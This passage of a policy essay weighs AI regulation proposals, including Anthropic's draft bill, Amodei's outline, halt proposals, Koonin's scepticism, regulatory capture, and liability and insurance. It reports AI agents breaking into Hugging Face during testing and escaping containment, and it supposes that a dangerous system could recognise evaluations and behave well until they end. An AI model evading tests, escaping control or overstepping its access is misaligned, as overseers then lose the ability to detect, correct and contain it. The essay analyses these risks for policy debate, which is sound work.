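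The order in which Congress acted would also matter. OpenAI's plan would override state laws that deal with the same frontier risks. Congress could write that override in a few lines, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests, and there is no agreed way to measure the danger of loss of control. If the override came first, California's SB 53 could stop applying well before anything replaced it.

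Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aviation, would let the government block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. The company published it together with a second framework on protecting workers from displacement (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the safety rules would cover only companies that have very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

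### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company described it as a version of the June framework in legislative language. In the draft, the power to block a model was much harder to use than the comparison with aviation suggests. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the procedure:

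1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. The department may then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.

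The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

Many critics thought the trigger for government action was far too narrow. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not step in over a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or over harms such as AI-powered fraud. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) points out that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage would not meet the threshold. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable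 and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which fell far short of both figures.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law. He added that it would not free companies from liability or limit the government's other tools. He also agreed that it was probably time to revisit the threshold.

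His first point is accurate, but California uses the threshold to define which risks a developer has to assess and disclose. The draft would use it to limit when officials can ask for a model to be stopped, and a high bar is much more serious there. The draft's list of dangers also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's definition includes. The claim about the government's other tools is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspension by any other federal body. Export controls on foreign customers might survive because they restrict access without suspending the model, but the companies and the government would probably fight over that in court.

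Some of the criticism goes too far. The test concerns the damage a model might do, and a model that broke into one company fairly easily could pose a foreseeable risk of much greater damage elsewhere. Stopping a model is also expensive. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, 50 deaths come to $500 million, and switching off a model that millions of people use at work might soon cost them more than that. Shutting down a general-purpose model is also not a sensible response to most fraud.

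A high bar for using a drastic power is reasonable if officials also have milder powers that are easier to use, but the draft offers few of these. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the Department of Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If officials were worried about a model but could not prove an imminent catastrophe, they could do little beyond reading the reports.

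The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the figures. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. A judge could accept the results and still find that no harm was imminent. Once someone did try, an order might come too late. Prior approval is supposed to deal with this situation by acting on what a system can do before anyone uses it to cause harm.

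The judge would also have to decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. In response, thezvi argues that workplace hazards do not include mistakes that could be permanent for everyone, and that even in workplace cases officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

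A government might abuse the power to stop AI systems, which is a serious argument for making that power hard to use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. He notes that rule-making and emergency shutdown, the two powers that Anthropic weakened most, are also the easiest for a president to use against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because, according to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

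That experience supports involving a judge but is little guide to how strict a standard the judge should apply. A judge could review a temporary suspension within a few days of its start, which would protect the public first and the company soon afterwards. The June suspension also shows that a suspension imposed without a proper procedure can end up sorting users by citizenship.

Bullock also expects the evaluators, who would register with the government but would not need a licence, to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A rule against tying payment to the result would not prevent this, because a developer could hire a more lenient firm the following year.

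The draft improved on earlier bills in some respects. A court could stop a developer from using a model internally as well as from releasing it, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on security and on AI systems that do AI research. After the complaints, Anthropic said it would revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

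### Regulating the company instead of the model

Both companies' plans need a way to decide which systems must be tested. Legislators have often relied on the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should be based on the company instead.

The main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so it did better on many tasks when it had more time to compute. Many people had expected the next advance to come from an even larger training run. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

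Ball and Ramakrishnan also find that training computation is surprisingly hard to define. Engineers often have to restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and a legislator would have to decide whether the lost work counts. Companies use existing models to produce training data for new ones, which also takes computation. If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, a model built on that design may need far less computation than the system that discovered it. A law could settle each of these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

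A rule based on the company might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Spending is easier to audit than computation and does not depend on how a model works. Such a rule also covers activities that are not tied to a single model, such as protecting secret training methods or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Because the rule applies to the company, officials can ask about a system that the company uses internally and never intends to sell.

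The proposal sets out who the rules cover, and it can be combined with almost any duty, from publishing a report to getting permission before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on which duties are right. Ramakrishnan has since made clear that he finds some combinations inadequate, calling Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad".

A rule based on spending would also miss a small company that builds a dangerous system cheaply, or adapts somebody else's open-weight model, until the company grew. This matters less while frontier development costs hundreds of millions of dollars and only five to ten American companies can do it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025. Anthropic's framework covers only developers with a very large model and either high revenue or high spending, so a developer below the model threshold, or below both financial thresholds, would be exempt.

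### Checks before training and internal use

A test at release comes after the developer has trained the model and perhaps used it for months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

Amodei's November essay proposes earlier checks, under a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how quickly AI systems can be used to improve their successors, and pacing the development of frontier models. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, and officials could block a release that posed an unacceptable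 risk. Officials could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly develop better AI systems. Ignoring training time, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. Training a frontier model now takes long enough that the wait would seldom be the main constraint. It would start to matter if AI systems made development much faster, which is also when people would have the least time to notice that something had gone wrong.

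The essay also differs from the October draft on the role of states. InfoCom reports that federal law would set minimum requirements, states could go further, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm. The table compares the four plans.

| Plan | Who can stop a model | What they can stop | State laws on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Only the developer; CAISI recommends | — | Overridden |
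| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The government | Deployment, including after release | Stay in force unless federal law is strong |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | Release and internal use | Many overridden |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Public authorities | Training, internal use and release | States may be stricter |

Amodei calls his plan an early outline, and turning it into a bill would be harder than writing the essay. Anthropic has already acted on part of it by delaying the main training run of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to better protect the model's parameters and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. He accepts that voluntary steps like this are not enough,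 because a single company that breaks its commitments can put the public at risk.

### The case for a halt

Some people think even these checks would come too late. They want governments to agree internationally to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities across the board, until someone can show that it is safe. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years, TechSpot reports. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. Hashim reads Anthropic's October draft as preventing state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which would rule out such orders from those courts.

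The case for a halt rests on doubt that tests can detect the most dangerous systems. A system capable enough to escape human control may also be capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The detection rate for such a system might be close to zero. Even if the law covered every system and the regulator was willing to block any of them, the most dangerous one would then get through because it had passed the test. Requiring approval before training would not solve this unless officials could predict what a training run would produce.

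Weaker rules can still help. Export controls on advanced chips slow development in other countries and so reduce the pressure to race. Published test results and whistleblower protections make people more likely to hear about an alarming event inside a company, which might persuade governments to do more. Officials can also use reporting rules to find out who can build the most advanced systems, which they would need to know to enforce any halt. Compulsory tests may catch some dangerous models, especially those that do not conceal anything.

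None of these measures makes an AI system's aims safer. A published safety framework is a promise written by the company itself, and incident reports help only if people survive the incident and can learn from it. Export controls don't reduce competition between American companies. Someone who expects the first failure to be unrecoverable would welcome a small improvement in the odds but still consider most of the problem unsolved.

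It is also uncertain whether weak rules lead to stronger ones. Legislators who have passed one AI law may find a second easier to pass, or may feel that they have dealt with the subject. Hashim worried that the October draft would have the second effect. It would have overridden state laws and prevented the department from tightening the federal rules, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened them. Supporters of a halt can much more easily accept a weak rule that leaves stronger ones possible.

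The proposal has to be international because of the same competition that weakens voluntary restraint. If one country stopped alone, developers elsewhere could carry on and might reach the dangerous systems first. Amodei uses this as an argument against a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI before democracies do, and he proposes stricter controls on exports to China so that American companies can go more slowly. Supporters of a halt would answer that this is why the agreement has to include China. Such an agreement would depend largely on whether each side could verify that the other had stopped.

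A halt would also delay any cures that AI might find, and people would die of those diseases in the meantime. In earlier work on the choice between growth and extinction, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. That analysis takes the risk as fixed. Waiting may still be better if a pause of a few years would make the risk much smaller, but if safety research made little progress in that time, the pause would do a lot of harm for little benefit.

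Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and those who want a halt therefore disagree partly about the evidence, and new results on testing or alignment could narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about who should judge the evidence, since a promise to stop leaves the decision with a company that stands to earn a great deal by continuing.

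## The case that regulation cannot reach the worst risks, or makes them worse

Supporters of a halt want an international agreement because no country can stop dangerous AI alone. Koonin (2026), a former BP chief scientist and US energy official now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, accepts that premise. But in *Regulating AI Development*, he says he thinks no such agreement would hold, and that governments should prepare for capable AI instead of trying to prevent it. Other sceptics go further and expect rules to make a disaster more likely.

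### Three obstacles to controlling development

Koonin separates rules on how people use AI from rules on the development of more capable models. He does not object to rules on use. Governments can regulate AI in hiring, medical diagnosis and driverless cars because they have authority over the businesses that use it, and many already do. He thinks developing a frontier model is different because people in dozens of countries are working on it with published methods and chips that anyone can buy. He complains that talk of "regulating AI" as a single project makes controlling development seem as practical as controlling use.

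The EU's duties on frontier models apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. They can reach foreign developers that want European customers, but not those that don't.

The first obstacle is verification. A nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large enough for satellites to see. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded inspection for a time, but Koonin still counts nuclear inspection as a partial success. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that suddenly vaccinates its own population may reveal its plans. Koonin finds nothing comparable for AI. From the outside, a computer cluster training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. AI may also weaken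 the controls on biological weapons by helping people design sequences that the screening databases don't recognise.

This argument is convincing for finished models and for training on a modest scale. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, less than half the size of the one OpenAI trained in 2020, though a model of that size can now do far more. The argument is less convincing for frontier training, which requires data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

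The second obstacle is national self-interest. Koonin observes that countries tend to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot. He compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments delivered far less than they promised at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris. Cutting emissions costs particular industries money now, while the benefits come later and go partly to countries that did nothing. With AI, countries also have a military reason to cheat, because a country that kept to a limit while its rival ignored it would fall behind in weapons and intelligence as well as in trade. He expects that outsiders could tell whether a democracy was complying but not whether an authoritarian state was, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

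The climate comparison is imperfect because a country that burns coal passes most of the damage on to others, while a government that lost control of an AI system might be its first victim. If leaders believed that, they would have a selfish reason to hold back. Rogoff (2026), a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, similarly argues that winning the race will matter little if it creates hazards that no country can contain. A shared fear doesn't solve the verification problem, though, because each side would still worry that the other was cheating.

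Koonin's third obstacle is the breadth of AI's benefits. Most countries gave up very little in daily life by not building nuclear weapons. Restraining AI would mean slower drug development and worse cancer diagnosis. Doctors, farmers and programmers would all have reason to object, and he doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. He acknowledges that many Americans dislike AI, but thinks they object mostly to its use in areas such as hiring and policing, rather than to the United States leading its development.

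Recent polling suggests that he underestimates the demand for restraint. Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong rules, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. But it is easy to support safety in a survey that doesn't ask people to give anything up, and the same respondents might feel differently about a rule that delayed a treatment they needed.

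### What Koonin would do instead

Koonin thinks AI's risks are too broad, its uses too flexible and its progress too fast for a formal test to be an effective condition of release. He has more respect for a proposal to supervise AI developers the way examiners supervise banks, by staying in constant contact with the company instead of judging one product at a time. But bank supervision works because a bank can't easily leave. It needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models openly.

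The largest developers' threat to leave is weaker than it sounds. They would have to move their staff and replace their American data centres, and they would still want American customers. The US government could also interrupt their business at short notice, as it did to Anthropic in June. Publishing a frontier model would mean giving away a product that was very expensive to develop. A small laboratory has much less to lose and could leave more easily.

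Koonin does want some regulation. He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. Officials could require a company to reduce a risk before it became a public crisis. He would also spend public money on protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, and on interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave. Internationally, he would seek only narrow agreements on uses with few benefits, such as AI designed to develop biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons.

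In practice this is fairly close to what many supporters of regulation want. Koonin rejects approval before release because it implies that officials can stop something, but an official who can require a safeguard before a launch has part of that power. His three obstacles count against any national rule meant to keep dangerous AI from existing anywhere, however well drafted, but they count much less against a rule meant to lower the risk from the companies now at the frontier.

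Koonin also wants the United States to stay in the lead, because he would rather have the most capable models held by companies that answer to courts and voters. This fits awkwardly with his warning that anyone with a credit card and a cloud account can build a capable system. If that were true of the most dangerous systems, it would matter little who led, but if only a few companies can build them, a government has only those few to regulate. He could reply that frontier models are expensive to build but the models of two years ago are cheap to reproduce. That is probably right, and it would mean that frontier rules are useful mainly for giving hospitals and power companies time to prepare for a capability before everyone has it.

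### What a panel of experts thought in 2025

Some AI policy specialists have also been pessimistic about strict rules. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study for the research organisation RAND in which 24 US-based experts assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure. In this Delphi study, the experts gave their views over three rounds in January and February 2025 and could revise them in the light of the group's answers.

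The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more sceptical about feasibility. They thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They ranked mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

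These ratings of desirability and feasibility do not measure how much any rule reduces the risk. An expert might rate mandatory audits poorly because Congress would never pass them, however effective the audits would be. Only 24 people took part, so the results may also depend a good deal on whom Romanosky and colleagues invited.

The timing probably made the panel more pessimistic. In January 2025 the new Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's executive order on AI, which made federal rules seem especially unlikely. Since then Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. The panel also answered before the incidents of 2026. By late August, according to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. The companies had these failures despite their voluntary safety policies, so experts might well rate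 voluntary standards lower today.

The forecast about Congress has held up better, even after the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 elections. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin sees a better chance for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft.

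### Whether restraint loses a race

The displacement argument, usually made about China, is that a rule that slows careful developers could leave the most capable systems to careless ones. Koonin calls regulation that slows the West without slowing others equally "strategic abdication" rather than a safety policy.

The fullest reply comes from a law professor at Peking University. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets aside the question of whether countries ought to race and asks whether dropping safety rules would help one of them win. He argues that it would do so only if three assumptions held:

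- a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead;
- safety rules slow developers enough to matter;
- reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of having rushed.

Abiri disputes the first assumption with a public ranking in which users compare different models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that know-how spreads through published research, open-weight models and employees who change jobs. If a lead lasts only months, the danger a country accepts by giving up its safety rules will outlast the advantage it gains.

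The figures are old for a fast-moving field, and some exaggerate how far China had caught up. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, but the best models were already close to the maximum score and had little room to pull ahead. A brief lead could also be decisive if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits.

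His evidence also supports the other side. If Chinese companies catch up within months, an American rule that stops a dangerous system only postpones the danger by months, unless China stops its own companies too. Abiri and Koonin agree that capabilities spread quickly, but Abiri concludes that there is little point in rushing and Koonin that there is little point in prevention. Both can be right, because a few months is too short for a country to secure dominance but long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software.

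For the second assumption, Abiri draws mostly on other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. Reforms that began in 1992, when companies started paying fees for reviews, cut this to about 9.9 months, even though approvals rose. In Britain, firms that tested financial products in a supervised scheme, known as a regulatory sandbox, got permission to sell them 40% faster than usual. These cases are good evidence that a well-funded regulator with clear deadlines can work faster than a poorly funded one. They don't show that regulation causes no delay, because they only compare one way of regulating with another. Ten months would also be a long wait for companies that replace their best models several times a year.

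Abiri also disputes the idea that Chinese companies face no rules. Since August 2023 China has required security assessments for many AI services before companies offer them to the public, and Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, waited about six months for its assessment. But the rules cover public products and have a lot to do with political control of what chatbots say. Abiri also says Beijing keeps its oversight flexible enough to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The government might not delay a model that its army wanted, even if it delays chatbots for political reasons.

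On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a country that races ahead without safeguards soon gives its adversaries the same dangerous tools, because they can copy or steal what it builds. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race, or that such a race would be worth running.

The more a rule slows development, the more the displacement argument matters. If one country banned frontier training, the work would probably move elsewhere, however well legislators drafted the ban. But a duty to report incidents costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and hardly anyone would move abroad to avoid it.

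### How rules could add to the danger

Even if no developer left, a government might use its new powers badly. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments have poor incentives to deal with global risks. Politicians answer to voters in their own country at the next election, while most of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations. Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect that harm and look after small, well-organised groups. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

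**Regulatory capture.** A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the companies it oversees, as has happened in other industries. Tabarrok's closest parallel is the National Environmental Policy Act, which environmentalists won around 1970. He says it now exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms, and that its paperwork hurts a start-up more than Shell. He expects permits for AI models to develop the same problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also cites capture in arguing that the law should not try to keep up with new technology.

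California's AI law doesn't fit the parallel very well, since it puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. But large developers can still gain from a rule if they help write tests they know they will pass. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, said that rules built on testing and safeguards ran a high risk of being captured this way, resulting in a pause that spared the big companies that most needed it. He thought a general pause would be harder to capture because it is simpler. He also favoured making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, which gives a regulator friendly to the companies little room to favour them.

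Any regulator risks capture, but the effects depend on how the law is designed. A captured regulator that approves everything stops no more dangerous systems than having no regulator would. It makes matters worse if its approval protects companies in court, replaces a stricter state rule, or makes people less careful.

**False assurance.** Koonin warns that attempts at complete control can create an illusion of safety. A hospital might connect an approved model to more of its equipment and supervise it less. Whether this outweighs the benefit of testing depends on how many dangerous systems the tests catch. Suppose developers want to release two dangerous systems a year and the tests catch 80% of them, so an average of 0.4 get through. Testing then does more harm than good only if approval makes each system that gets through more than five times as likely to cause a disaster. If the tests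 catch just 20%, an average of 1.6 get through, and approval only has to raise each one's chance of causing a disaster by more than a quarter. In general, testing backfires when approval multiplies that chance by more than 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of dangerous systems the tests catch.

The danger is therefore greatest where tests are weakest, which may well be in detecting a system that could escape human control. That is a reason not to treat a passed test as a certificate of safety. A regulator can instead publish what it tested and what it could not rule out. Kokotajlo, replying to Tabarrok, proposed that companies publish their reasons for believing their systems have the intended goals. If the reasons were poor, everyone could see that, and the rule would make people more cautious.

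The people who fill in compliance forms may be the same people who would otherwise be looking for dangerous behaviour. Even Koonin's own proposal could have this problem, and he concedes that record-keeping duties can turn into "compliance theater". Abiri also accepts that bad rules are costly. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks especially hard.

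In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel (2023) criticises officials for writing rules before they understand the problem. Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation, borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" to describe this approach. He complains that proposals for licences and new agencies offered little evidence that they would work. A recent bill may have a similar fault. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the Sanders bill would ban. If that reading is right, the bill would outlaw ordinary products because of what their successors might do, though legislators could correct this by redrafting it.

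Broughel would rely more on companies regulating themselves, because they often have strong financial reasons to fix problems they cause and can act faster than officials. One of his examples is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to a project on aligning very capable AI, but OpenAI disbanded the project's team less than a year later. Market pressure is also weakest for catastrophes, where the harm to others is largest. Broughel thinks existential risks will probably need special and perhaps more aggressive measures, so he is mainly arguing for better evidence before legislating.

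Even a government that can stop private AI models is unlikely to restrain its own misuse of AI. Tabarrok points out that governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to slow useful applications of AI while they continue with autonomous weapons, propaganda and predictive policing. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal activity, is a small early sign of this.

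No ordinary safety law is likely to solve this problem, because few governments will let a civilian regulator stop their armed forces. That doesn't mean rules for private companies make military AI more dangerous, but they would if, for example, they drove researchers into military work or officials used them to take control of private models. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Tabarrok's post, feared that strong regulation could lead to totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at keeping it under control. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thought that advanced AI itself made such a regime more likely, and supported a pause partly to allow time to prevent one. Prompt court review of any order to block a model would help, though not in a country whose courts are weak.

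### Whether a flawed rule is better than none

Many people who want AI regulation expect some of it to go wrong. Kokotajlo told Tabarrok that these people knew about regulatory capture and bad incentives, but thought the world would be in more danger without rules. He compared regulation to surgery, which is risky but makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it. Ngo replied that people who think disaster is likely should be careful not to ruin the future in case they are wrong. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has much more to lose from a harmful law than someone who puts it at 80%.

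Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, estimated how much a pause would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile for people alive today. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could save all of them, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.7 percentage points. A smaller reduction could be enough, since AI is unlikely to prevent every death as soon as it arrives. Neither Barnett nor Kokotajlo had data to settle how much a pause would help. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10% and doubted that any measure could reduce it by that much.

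Tabarrok also had to explain why companies would do better than governments. A commenter called cousin_it accused him of leaving humanity's survival to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms do care about the future, because it affects what their assets are worth today. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good reason to expect a company to protect its own property, but a poor one to expect it to protect everyone else's, because the price of the farm would not fall if the farmer poisoned a river that flowed away from his land.

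Some sceptics think the law makes little difference either way, because someone will build the most powerful systems regardless. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, disagrees and argues that, unless Congress acts, American states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer also urged other companies to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even if someone was bound to build such a system eventually, the law could still affect when it arrived and how well its developers had tested it.

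State regulation also offers some protection against capture. *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes Rubenstein's view that America's decentralised system is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". If three state regulators each had an independent 30% chance of capture, the chance of all three being captured would be under 3%. The real chance would be higher, because the same companies lobby in every state. A state that remained independent would also need the power to stop a release, which California's officials lack. A federal law that overrode the states would remove this protection, because companies would then need to capture only one regulator.

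## The case for liability, insurance and resilience instead of prior approval

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer even if the developer has captured its regulator. Some critics of prior approval would therefore rely mainly on courts, which make companies pay for harm after it happens, and on insurers, which charge more for riskier behaviour. Others would focus mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks or accidents. Either approach would let developers release models without first getting official permission.

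### Liability compared with safety rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that affect whether lawsuits control a danger better than safety rules do: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better when companies know more than officials, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. A frontier developer knows far more than any agency about how it trained its model. It probably knows less than governments about how its model might be misused, since intelligence agencies know more about terrorist groups and governments keep much of nuclear weapons science secret. Neither developers nor officials can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do.

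The ability to pay counts heavily against liability for catastrophes, because no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide knows which company to sue, and American courts are already hearing such cases. But a bioterrorist is unlikely to reveal which model they used, and if it was an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators may never find out.

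Liability costs less to administer than prior approval because courts hear cases only when somebody claims to have suffered harm, while a regulator has to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. The saving is large in an industry with thousands of small firms, such as app development, but much smaller when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Liability therefore seems to work well for everyday harms but poorly for catastrophes. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, using liability for ordinary accidents and direct regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally best. Each method makes up for some of the other's faults, since regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable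 to pay damages.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. But its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion a year, and other people bear the rest.

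Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Insurers charge for the risk of a disaster every year, and a company that becomes safer can pay less. But the available cover is limited. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover commercially. The table shows how a policy of that size would affect the trillion-dollar developer and a much smaller one, assuming that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

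| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Damage in a disaster | $5 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected harm per year, at a 1% risk | $50 billion | $200 million |
| Owners' expected loss without insurance | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Owners' expected cost with a $20 billion policy | $10.2 billion | $200 million |

The policy closes the gap completely for the small developer. It could not afford $200 million a year for long, so it would have to reduce the risk or give up the product. The policy makes almost no difference for the large developer.

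Trout worries less about whether the largest companies can pay, because he asks only whether they could survive a $20 billion claim. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures are from early 2025 and both have grown enormously since. They now have strong financial reasons to avoid a $20 billion disaster, but the table suggests that they have far too little reason to avoid a $5 trillion one.

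### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

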